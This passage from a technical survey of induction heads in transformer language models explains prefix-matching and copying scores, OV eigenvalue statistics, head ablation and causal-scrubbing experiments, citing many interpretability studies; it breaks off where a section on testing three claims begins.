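Olsson and colleagues found that the trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score in their small attention-only models, though they show this in a plot and do not state a coefficient. The agreement is still useful because the two measures can be wrong in different ways. A head that looked a fixed distance back would not be expected to have a large trace, and a head with indiscriminate weights would get a low prefix-matching score.

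The trace covers only one route to the induction pattern. It leaves out queries that earlier layers have changed, so it misses the position-based route in GPT-2, and it is undefined for heads in the first layer. This kind of analysis is also much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour.

### Scores in current models

Even small models have heads with high scores. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, scored eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The highest-scoring head in each model scored between 0.869 (Pythia-70m) and 0.978 (Pythia-160m), against a chance level of about 0.011. Even the lowest of these is nearly 80 times chance, so luck in choosing the best of many heads cannot explain these scores.

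The boundary between induction heads and other heads is harder to draw. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a sharper division in small models than in large ones. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that scores decline gradually from one head to the next. But for heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token itself, the top three scored far above the rest.

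Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off. Fedorchenko and Alumäe take a fixed number of top-scoring heads, while *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) takes heads above the 95th percentile. The percentile rule selects about 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whatever their scores, and would do so even if none of them were induction heads.

Some published scores are difficult to interpret. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores across all heads of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Mistral-7B, and found that most heads in a model had similar scores. Under their formula, a typical head in Mistral would put about half of its attention on the induction target, out of more than 1,000 available positions. First-layer heads would do much the same, although they have no earlier heads to supply information about what preceded each token. The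 figures may reflect some rescaling or a different calculation, so it would be unwise to compare them with scores from other papers.

The score can still identify heads that do similar work on very different material. Fedorchenko and Alumäe studied speech recognisers in which a small trained network converts audio into vectors that an unmodified language model can read. They selected the 10 highest-scoring heads in each of three language models, using only random text. During transcription, these heads' attention to the audio peaked on the word the model was about to write for 64–76% of tokens, compared with 45–56% for the 10 heads that attended most to the audio. Blocking the high-scoring heads from attending to the audio also caused more transcription errors than blocking random heads.

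### What a high score leaves open

The score depends only on attention weights, so it does not show what a head writes. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, only seven of the roughly 51 heads that passed the cut-off for prefix matching also passed the one for copying. The score also does not show how literally a head matches tokens in other settings. Olsson and colleagues describe three high-scoring heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. The one that seemed to do plain copying had the lowest score, 0.75. A head that helped to translate between English, French and German scored 0.85. The head with the highest score, 0.94, could match lines of text by their pattern. For example, it matched "January bird" with "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, more than with "grey bird", which shares a word.

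A high score also does not show that the model depends on the head. Across Saldaña Ulloa's eight models, each model's top score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how much the model gained from context, but this was not statistically significant with so few models. Ablating the top-scoring head had clear effects in some models and weak ones in others.

Sabry and Belz tested the connection by adding repeated random snippets to the training text of some models. In their two smaller sizes, this produced high-scoring heads in earlier layers than usual. But removing high-scoring heads hurt these models less than it hurt models trained on natural text alone. Peak scores were far lower in their largest models (below 0.5, compared with nearly 1 in the smaller ones), although removing the top-scoring heads still hurt those models. Sabry and Belz suggest that wider models may spread induction over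 more heads, which would lower each head's score without making induction less important.

Repeated blocks give a head longer matches than ordinary text usually does. By the second token of the second copy, the last two tokens match an earlier pair, and the match grows by one token with every step. In a two-copy test with blocks of 25 tokens, a head that attended to the target only after two matching tokens would miss just one of the 24 positions that count, so it would score almost as well as a head that needed only one.

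This difference matters because longer matches attract more attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures attention in Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. Tokens that followed a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as those that followed a one-token match, and tokens that followed a three-token match drew even more. This preference may partly explain why the models in Xu's experiment completed so few isolated pairs of random tokens, even though top heads in small models score above 0.85 on repeated blocks. Repeating a single pair at varying distances would test a one-token match more directly.

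Heads with high scores may also do little on most text. The same paper attributes under 2% of all attention on prose to the classic induction route. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head's behaviour in a particular context departs from its average. On natural text, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the network's heads by this measure. On repeated text, four of them showed the largest increases of any head. A prefix-matching score near 1 therefore shows how a head responds when a long passage repeats, but not how often it finds a match in ordinary text.

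## Measuring what the head writes: the copying score

When a head attends from the second "urs" to "ley", it attends to the right token, but its OV circuit determines how this affects the prediction. The head might raise the logit of "ley", lower it (as some heads do to the tokens they attend to), or promote a different token. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) reports heads in several large models that respond to a country's name by promoting its capital. Only raising the logit of the attended token counts as copying. Researchers measure this either from the head's weights or from its output on sample text.

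### A matrix from tokens to tokens

Suppose a head puts all its attention on one position, and the residual stream there contains only the token's original vector. The head's direct effect on the logits then depends on four matrices:

M = W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E

The embedding W_E turns a token into its vector, W_V and W_O form the head's OV circuit, and W_U is the unembedding. M has one column for each token the head could attend to and one row for each token the model could predict. The entry in the column for "ley" and the row for "ten" is the amount that full attention to "ley" adds to the logit of "ten". At an attention weight of 0.5, the head would add half as much. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit.

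With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a way to summarise it. Copying maps something to itself, which suggested using eigenvectors. An eigenvector v satisfies Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. If λ is positive, v is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of the same combination. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries. One might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular words. If its eigenvalue were positive, attending to a plural word would favour plural words over singular ones, and attending to a singular word would favour singular words. A negative eigenvalue would reverse both effects.

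A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. So a head is unlikely to have nearly all positive eigenvalues by chance.

The eigenvalues also take little computation. A typical head passes everything through 64 dimensions, so M has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. The matrix products XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a researcher can move W_U W_O to the end and work with W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64.

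To get a single number for each head, Olsson and colleagues divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values:

OV statistic = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

The result is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and near 0 if they cancel out. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the sum of the eigenvalues is always real. This sum equals the trace of M, the total of all the tokens' effects on their own logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler version that counts the positive eigenvalues and ignores their size. If the eigenvalues are 10, −1 and −1, only a third are positive, but the OV statistic is 0.67.

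### The statistic on small matrices

The table shows three invented heads in a model whose vocabulary contains only "ley" and "ten". Each pair gives the changes in the logits of "ley" and "ten", in that order.

| Head | Attending to "ley" | Attending to "ten" | Eigenvalues | OV statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +4, +1 | +1, +4 | 5 and 3 | 1 |
| Swaps the two tokens | +1, +4 | +4, +1 | 5 and −3 | 0.25 |
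| Always favours "ley" | +5, −2 | +4, −1 | 3 and 1 | 1 |

The copying head's score is (5 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 1. The swapping head has an eigenvalue of −3 because attending to either token favours the other by 3 logits. Its score is still positive, (5 − 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25, because its other eigenvalue, 5, reflects an equal increase in both logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Subtracting the mean from each pair of numbers removes this increase and changes the swapping head's score to −1, while the copying head's stays at 1.

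The last head is a more serious problem because all its eigenvalues are positive, even though it promotes "ley" whatever it attends to, and attending to "ten" lowers the logit of "ten". Subtracting the means does not help. Elhage and colleagues warn that such cases are possible because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another. They regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a head is "copying on average", but not as proof. They also considered looking at the diagonal of M, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but did not find any of these measures fully robust.

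In practice, the statistic agreed with inspection of the weights. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying. Induction needs two layers, so none of these can be induction heads. The OV statistic can therefore identify copying but not induction.

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues plotted each head's OV statistic against the same statistic for the QK term that matches the current token with the one before the attended position. Both values were extremely high for all the induction heads. The researchers argued that this result was not circular, even though they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. Strong K-composition gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in the QK term, and even less reason to expect them in the OV circuit, which plays no part in a head's own K-composition.

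### Copying matrices in larger models

In later layers, the residual stream at "ley" contains much more than the token's original vector, so M may describe a head's behaviour less accurately. Passing the token vectors through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying partly remedies this. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, researchers have done this for heads that promote the next item in a series, such as the next month.

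Elhelo and Geva tested how well the uncorrected matrix M predicts what heads write in Llama-3.1 8B. Their copying measure is the share of tokens that are among the three tokens M promotes most when given that token as input. They compared this with each head's actual output when the model was given short prompts such as "This is a document about England". Across heads, the correlation was 0.73. It rose only to 0.76 when they made each head attend only to the token being tested, so information from other positions explained little of the mismatch between the measure and the output. For copying people's names, the correlation was 0.95 in both cases.

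They also removed the heads that scored highest for copying. Accuracy on a copying task fell from 1.00 to 0.68, whereas removing random heads caused no change. Removing the high-scoring heads also lowered accuracy on control tasks, but only from 0.95 to 0.88, so the damage was fairly specific to copying. These heads need not all be induction heads, since the copying score doesn't depend on where they attend. But the result shows that researchers can find heads that matter for copying from the weights alone, even in models with many layers.

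### The copying score of 2022

For models where analysing the weights is difficult, Olsson and colleagues measured copying from what a head writes as the model runs:

1. They gave the model 25 random tokens, chosen as in the prefix-matching test but not repeated.
2. They computed the head's direct effect on every logit.
3. They subtracted the mean, so that raising all logits equally would not count.
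4. They set negative values to zero, so that only increases remained.
5. They compared the increase for the token the head was attending to with the total increase for all the tokens in the sample.
6. They rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1 and averaged it over 10 samples.

Writing d(t) for the head's direct effect on the logit of token t, and B for the token it attends to, the simplest reading of this procedure is

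r(t) = max(0, d(t) − mean of d)

copying score = 2 · r(B) / Σ r(t) − 1

where the sum runs over the tokens in the sample. Suppose the whole vocabulary is "kite", "plum", "fog" and "tin", and a head attending to "plum" changes their logits by 3, 6, 0 and −1. The mean is 2, so subtracting it gives 1, 4, −2 and −3, and the increases that remain are 1 for "kite" and 4 for "plum". The share for "plum" is 4/5, and the copying score is 0.6.

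The original description differs from this formula only in giving the range before rescaling as 0 to 0.5, whereas a simple share runs from 0 to 1. Olsson and colleagues may have added the attended token's increase to the total a second time, which would give 0.5 for a perfect copier. After rescaling, the two calculations give the same scores at the extremes but differ in between.

Under either reading, a head that scores 0 gives the token it attends to between a third and a half of the total increase. A head that treated that token like any other would give it about one twenty-fifth and would score about −0.9. Even a slightly positive score is therefore evidence of considerable copying.

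Olsson and colleagues say they left the start-of-sequence token out of the copying test by mistake, although they had used one in the prefix-matching test. An induction head has nothing to match in 25 unrepeated tokens and would normally attend to the start token. Without it, the head has to attend to some of the random tokens, perhaps in an unusual way, so some copying scores may be misleading.

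Even so, they found that the score correlated well with the OV statistic in their small attention-only models, though they again show this only in a plot. The agreement makes it less likely that the score merely reflects the choice of test sequences, because the OV statistic does not use any. It is weaker evidence about indirect effects, because both measures ignore what later layers do with the head's output.

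In both small and large models, heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially when the prefix-matching score was very high. A strong induction pattern is therefore some reason to expect copying, though the exceptions are informative.

### Three heads in a large model

Olsson and colleagues also give copying scores for the three heads described earlier, from their 13-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the attended token's approximate share of the total increase, calculated from the copying score. The lower figure is correct if they counted that token's increase twice, and the higher figure is correct if the score is a simple share.

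| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score | Attended token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 | 90–95% |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 | 43–60% |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 | 73–85% |

A head's attention pattern does not determine what it writes. The literal copying head has the highest copying score, even though it attends to the induction target least strongly. The translation head, which attends to the target more strongly, copies much less directly.

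The translation head may still contribute substantially to the model's predictions despite its low copying score, because the score counts only a head's direct effect on the token it attends to. If a head attends to "dog" and promotes the French word "chien", the score does not count the effect on "chien". It also omits effects that depend on later layers processing the head's output, and most of the model comes after the translation head, which is in layer 7 of 40. Olsson and colleagues found that the head's direct effects favoured the correct translation on the whole, but did not always raise its logit, even when the head attended to the matching word in the other language. They guessed that later layers needed to process the head's output further.

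Later experiments on other models make this guess more plausible. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7b, they took the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads while the model was translating a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a run translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore supplied the meaning but did not determine the language. Patching another group of heads changed the language but not the meaning.

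A head that writes a meaning in this form could be essential for translation while having little direct effect on the attended token. This is not a direct test of the 2022 translation head, which scored 0.85 for attending to the *next* token, whereas concept heads mostly attend to the last token of a word. One head can do both, since Feucht and colleagues found that the head with the third-highest token-copying score in Llama-2-7b also paid considerable attention to the ends of words.

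The difference between copying tokens and copying meanings also appears in the weights. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) sums the OV matrices of the strongest token induction heads, does the same for concept induction heads, and applies each sum to the model's internal vectors. The token sum emphasizes how a word is written, and the concept sum emphasizes what it means.

### Including indirect effects

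Feucht and colleagues measured token copying by activation patching, which captures indirect effects as well as direct ones. They ran the model on a prompt containing a random token sequence twice, and saved each head's output at the point in the second copy where the next token should repeat. They then inserted this output into a run where different tokens replaced the first copy. A head's token-copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct next token.

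Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, the patching score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the induction target, weighted by the length of the value vectors. The attention pattern is therefore informative, but a linear prediction from it would account for only about 40% of the variation in how much heads help the model copy. The patching score may miss heads that work only in combination.

### Using the two scores together

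The original tests measured copying and prefix matching on different sequences, so the copying score did not show what a head writes when it has found a match. Some later papers measure both on the same repeated blocks. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) does this with 200 sequences of digits, operators and common mathematical tokens. It defines copying as the head's direct effect on the correct next token in the second copy, then multiplies this by the prefix-matching score to get one "induction score".

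A product is convenient for ranking heads but doesn't show why a head ranks low. Multiplying the 2022 scores would give 0.67 for the literal copying head, 0.65 for the pattern-matching head and 0.17 for the translation head. A head that copied perfectly but rarely attended to the induction target could also get 0.17. *The Readout Shortcut* avoids this by releasing each head's two scores separately.

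Keeping the scores separate can also help rule out a simple explanation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identifies ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which respond when a prompt contains a cue naming a particular answer. These could have been induction heads repeating that answer, but none passed the thresholds for both scores, and their direct copying was no greater than expected by chance. So they are not induction heads in the usual sense. As the translation head shows, though, a weak direct effect does not rule out an indirect role in repeating the answer.

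### Which training examples build induction heads

Training experiments give another reason to measure what a head writes. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training examples that cause induction heads to form in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a chosen measurement would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Repeating the highest-ranked examples during training made induction heads form sooner, and excluding them made the heads form later or more weakly. Repeating or excluding random examples had little effect.

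Chen and colleagues usually probed a head by measuring its direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. A head does well on this probe only if it attends to the right token and also copies it. They then tried a probe that used only the prefix-matching score, and the examples selected with it were less effective at promoting induction heads.

The likely reason is that W_V and W_O do not affect a head's own attention pattern, so a probe based only on attention doesn't measure whether an example improves what the head writes. The full probe also did better than a control matched to the selected examples on properties including repeated sequences of two and three tokens, so it was detecting more than simple repetition.

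Chen and colleagues mainly used the prefix-matching score to track how quickly induction heads formed. If they also used it to compare the probes, the result is more striking, because the full probe would have been better even at finding examples that improve the attention pattern.

The prefix-matching score did work well for tracking a head that had already been identified. An experiment on the 14-million-parameter model removed one induction head at successive points in training and measured how far the correct token's logit fell. The test sequences contained three random tokens A B C, then a gap, then A B, so the correct answer was C. The drop in the logit grew during the same period that the head's prefix-matching score rose, and the two measures ranked the training runs in the same order.

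## Removing heads one at a time in small models

Prefix-matching and copying scores measure how a head behaves on random tokens. To test whether models depend on high-scoring heads when predicting ordinary text, Olsson and colleagues removed the heads of 12 small models one at a time and measured what changed. For these models, the ablations are by far their strongest evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text.

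Six of the models have only attention layers, and the other six also have MLP layers. The models in each group have one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer. Olsson and colleagues trained every model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots during training so they could see when a head began to matter. For each ablation, they set one head's output to zero, ran the model on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each, and recorded the losses. They report more than 50,000 ablations. The six models in one group have 252 heads in total, so testing every head at every snapshot takes 50,400 ablations for that group alone.

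### The in-context learning score

Their main measure compares a late position in the text with an early one:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 500 − average loss at token 50

If the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 nats at token 500, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means more in-context learning, and a score of −0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. The language and type of document are usually clear by token 50. The choice of positions is otherwise fairly arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues found that other choices did not change their conclusions.

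The score measures the difference in loss between two token positions, not how good a model is overall. After induction heads form, this difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, because the larger model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. An ablation that raises the loss equally at both positions leaves the score unchanged.

The choice of measure affects which heads appear important. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to performance on tasks that the models had to pick up from examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to the in-context learning score. The harm from removing function-vector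 heads largely levelled off after the early part of a text, but the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. A measure that subtracts early loss from late loss will therefore tend to make induction heads look more important.

### What the ablations showed

In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the time the heads began to form until the end of training. The plots for models with MLP layers look much the same.

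For most of the other heads, removing the head increased the gap between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500. Olsson and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. Suppose a head helps with common phrases, and removing it raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.3. By token 500, some of those phrases have already appeared in the text, so the model can copy them and the loss rises only from 2.6 to 2.8. The model has become worse at both positions, but the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.5.

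The other heads serve as a control. Removing them widened the gap, whereas removing induction heads narrowed it, so general damage to the model can't alone explain why induction heads matter.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether removing a head reversed what the model had learned while induction heads were forming. They took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and listed how much the loss on each token changed over that period. They scaled this list to length 1 and calculated its dot product with the changes in loss caused by removing a head. Suppose there are only three tokens, and over that period the model gets better at predicting a repeated name, gets worse at predicting a new name after a familiar title, and stays the same on the third token, which gives the scaled list (−0.8, 0.6, 0). If removing a head changes the three losses by 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, the dot product is −0.32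 − 0.18 + 0 = −0.5. The negative sign means that removing the head partly undoes the earlier change. Induction heads had negative values.

Olsson and colleagues list some exceptions as unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, one head that developed in the second half of training was not an induction head, but removing it also had an effect like reversing the change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head moved the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

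That last head may have attended to the right token but suppressed it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports such heads in a later model. Two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores suppressed the correct token, as did six of the top ten in a version of the model trained with less copying.

### Holding the attention patterns fixed

The main results come from pattern-preserving ablation, which requires two runs on each text:

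1. Olsson and colleagues ran the complete model, saved every head's attention pattern and discarded the predictions.
2. They ran the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and forced every head to use its saved pattern.

In a full ablation, by contrast, later heads compute new queries and keys, so they may attend somewhere else.

Freezing the patterns makes it easier to separate the contributions of different heads. As Elhage and colleagues had shown, an attention-only model with fixed patterns is linear, apart from a rescaling step. In a two-layer model, the logits at each position are a sum:

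logits = D + Σ T(g) + Σ T(h) + Σ T(g, h)

g stands for any first-layer head and h for any second-layer head. D is what the current token contributes directly, T(g) and T(h) are the heads' direct effects, and T(g, h) is the part of g's output that h reads and passes on. Removing a head subtracts every term that contains it. Since D depends only on the current token, everything the model gains from context comes from the terms with heads.

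The heads' contributions are only approximately additive. Removing either head g or head h eliminates the term T(g, h), so summing the effects of separate ablations counts it twice. The loss is also a nonlinear function of the logits. Olsson and colleagues still consider the relationship close enough to linear for ablation to be a principled measure of each head's contribution.

Freezing the attention patterns could not have exaggerated the importance of induction heads in the attention-only models. These heads form in the last layer, so removing them cannot change any later head's pattern, and full and pattern-preserving ablation give the same result. In the five- and six-layer models with MLP layers, induction heads form more often in the second-to-last layer, so the two methods can give different results.

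### Why previous-token heads seem not to matter

Freezing the attention patterns hides the importance of heads that affect where other heads attend, because an induction head still attends to the right token even when the previous-token head it relies on is removed.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each input shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the images, and the model has to give that image's label. Singh and colleagues assigned the labels at random for every input, so the model could succeed only by finding the earlier image and copying the label after it. The trained model was right 99.99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels shown.

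The researchers identified three previous-token heads in the first layer from their attention patterns. They then removed either these heads or the other five first-layer heads. In one condition, they preserved the second layer's attention patterns. In the other, they preserved its value vectors but let the patterns change.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
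|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Removing the previous-token heads seems to have no effect when attention patterns are preserved, but it causes a drop of 30 percentage points when the patterns can change. The other five heads show the opposite result because they mainly supply information that second-layer heads copy.

Reading attention patterns has the same limitation, since an induction head's pattern does not show which earlier head guided its attention. If a head has a high prefix-matching score and removing it in this way hurts the model's performance, that is good evidence that the head's output is useful, but it does not show how the head found its target.

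Researchers can find heads that affect where later heads attend by removing a head, letting the later attention patterns change, and measuring them directly. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with sequences in which the correct next token depends on the wider context. Setting the output of a single "context matching" head to zero substantially reduced a later induction head's attention to the right token. Removing all such heads hurt the model's predictions much more than removing the same number of random heads, which did almost no harm in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters.

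### MLP layers and larger models

In models with MLP layers, a neuron can combine the outputs of several heads nonlinearly, so the logits are no longer a simple sum of contributions from heads, even when the attention patterns are fixed. This makes the effect of removing one head harder to interpret.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, a + c − 1), where a is a signal between 0 and 1 from one head and c is a constant 1 from another. The neuron normally outputs a. Without the second head, it outputs max(0, a − 1), which is always 0, so the second head seems essential even though it carried no information about the text. Removing a head can also make it seem less important than it is, because a neuron that can get the same signal from either of two heads may be little affected by losing one.

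The rescaling step before the logits can also hide a head's importance, even in attention-only models. If two heads raise the same logit and one is removed, the rescaling may amplify what remains.

Olsson and colleagues conclude only for small attention-only models that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning. For small models with MLP layers, they consider the ablations strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most of it.

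"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no such tests for its six larger models because removing every head in turn would have taken too much computation. The paper estimates that the computation needed grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times larger would need about 10,000 times as much. Its case for these models rests mainly on correlations and on similarities with the small ones.

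### Several heads that share one job

Removing one head at a time is also misleading when several heads do the same thing. In Singh and colleagues' model, all eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. The researchers measured each head's "induction strength", its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. Removing any one head other than the strongest, head 3, had almost no effect on accuracy, and even without head 3 the model was right about 98% of the time.

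They then removed every second-layer head except one. Accuracy closely followed the remaining head's induction strength, and head 3 alone achieved about 98%. The other seven heads together were therefore about as good as head 3. Removing heads individually would have suggested that most of them were useless. In this model, the attention pattern was a better guide to what a head could do.

The same problem affected the three previous-token heads. Only one had a strong effect when removed alone, but each was enough on its own to support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

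Singh and colleagues also controlled the model's activations throughout training, a technique they call clamping. The model could still learn the task almost perfectly with only one second-layer head active from the start, whichever head they chose. It therefore did not need several induction heads, though having them sped up learning.

Clamping also made it possible to study separately how the model learned to match images and how it learned to copy labels. Matching took longer to learn with more images, and copying took much longer with more labels, but neither change slowed the other skill. An induction head may therefore form late because copying is hard to learn, even if finding the right token is easy, and its attention pattern alone would not show this cause.

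On natural text, induction heads in the same model can differ in which repeated sequences they help predict. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer attention-only model in which two heads stood out on the 2022 scores. They replaced each head's output with its average and looked at the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. For both heads, these were mainly tokens that completed a repeated sequence, but one head's examples contained more punctuation and special characters.

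This agreed with the refined local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a head is from how much the loss rises when its weights change slightly. The two heads had almost the same value on general text, but the head associated with punctuation had a clearly higher value on computer code. Heads with similar attention scores can therefore matter for different kinds of text. However, the evidence from ablation partly depends on attention, because Wang and colleagues counted a token as a case of induction only if attention fell mainly on the expected position.

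Wang and colleagues also tracked the in-context learning score during training with one of the two heads removed, which showed when the other began to contribute. The two heads developed several thousand training steps apart.

### An important head with a low score

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found a head that mattered a great deal despite its low induction strength. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on sequences that define a ranking of seven images. Each sequence shows every pair of neighbours in the ranking in both orders, with a label for which image ranks higher, and then shows one of the pairs again. The model learned to answer by finding the earlier copy of the pair and repeating its label, using previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

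When Geerts and colleagues removed the second-layer heads one at a time, only head 4 (head 0 in one figure caption) had a large effect, although its induction strength was low. They then kept only head 4 and one other second-layer head at a time, and the model performed better when the other head had higher induction strength.

They suggest that head 4 routes essential information while the other heads do the matching. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so head 4 cannot send this information to the other second-layer heads and must affect the output alongside them. It might add a constant that the output depends on. Mean ablation could test this because it would preserve such a constant.

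Ranking the heads by attention would put head 4 near the bottom, while ranking them by the effect of removing each one would put it first and show little difference between the others. The attention ranking is accurate for the heads that do the matching, provided head 4 is present, but it cannot show how they compare with a head that does something else. Removing only high-scoring heads can therefore show whether those heads matter, but not whether others do too. Olsson and colleagues noticed the unexplained head in their six-layer attention-only model only because they removed each head in turn, whatever its score.

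## Testing the full explanation by replacing activations

Removing an induction head shows how much a model relies on it, but not whether the head works as the two-head account describes. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes evidence for this mechanism from evidence that a head meets the behavioural definition. A head could meet that definition but find its targets by some other means, or do other work as well.

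Three experiments tested the mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. In each, researchers replaced some activations, either with what the account predicts or with activations from another text that should make no difference if the account is right. The results showed that attention patterns had correctly indicated which heads were involved and the main rule they follow. The patterns had not revealed much of the information that goes into the queries and keys, or that one of the heads had a second function.

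### Writing the attention pattern by hand

Adam Scherlis, an interpretability researcher, described the simplest of these experiments in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper. He replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised version, left its OV circuit unchanged, and compared the loss with that after removing the head. For example, if removing a head raised the loss from 3.00 to 3.20 and using the idealised pattern gave a loss of 3.07, the pattern would have recovered 65% of the increase.

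For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, Scherlis used a simple rule in which the head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, and also to the first token of the text, which such heads attend to when they find no match. This recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, so that [A][B][C] … [A][B] leads to [C], recovered another 10%.

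The previous-token head therefore does almost exactly what its pattern suggests, while about a quarter of the induction head's contribution remains unexplained. Scherlis also found that the induction head's OV circuit does some fuzzy matching between tokens with similar meanings. That cannot account for the unexplained quarter, because the test left the real OV circuit in place. The induction head must sometimes attend in useful ways that the rule leaves out.

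A handwritten pattern also bypasses whatever normally produces it, so the experiment does not test whether the previous-token head supplies the induction head's keys. Scherlis relied on the weights for that, where K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, applied the same idea to whole models. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They replaced the real patterns with the predicted ones in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, starting with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by as little as 16%, or about 0.15 nats of loss. Using programs of the wrong type for only 5–10% of the heads raised perplexity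 by more than 1,000%, which was worse than deleting those heads.

The easiest heads to imitate are often ones the model barely needs, which makes this result less impressive. Many of the programs attend mainly to the first token. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs was no better than deleting them until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. A successful replacement is informative only if removing the head does harm, which is why Scherlis's percentages are measured relative to the damage from ablation. Hayes and colleagues also measured perplexity on simple children's stories, the same kind of text they used to write the programs. Their experiment covers all kinds of heads, not just induction heads.

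### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that also tests where a head's queries, keys and values come from. Any explanation of a network implies that some internal values don't matter, or matter only in certain respects. If the explanation is correct, researchers can replace those values with ones from other texts without making the model perform worse. For example, if an induction head's query depends only on the current token, everything else that feeds into the query can come from an unrelated text. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that an explanation allows and measures the loss.

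The team applied this to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each. The model uses position only to compute queries and keys and never writes it into the residual stream, so its heads could not use the position-based route to induction. The researchers chose the heads from their attention patterns. Heads are labeled by layer, then head number, both counted from zero. Heads 1.5 and 1.6, the two that attend back to "ley" in the Dursley phrase, appeared to be induction heads, and head 0.0 appeared to be a previous-token head on ordinary web text.

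They measured the loss only when the current token was on a list of tokens after which induction tends to beat a guess based on which words usually follow each other. They did not check whether induction helped in each individual case. On this selection, replacing the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 with their outputs on other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads chosen by eye did matter. (A loss of 0.160 is suspiciously low for such a small model. The team may have averaged over all tokens and counted the unselected ones as zero, which would not affect the percentages below.)

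The gap of 0.053 then served as the yardstick:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the explanation) / 0.053

The team divided the textbook account into three claims and tested each one separately:

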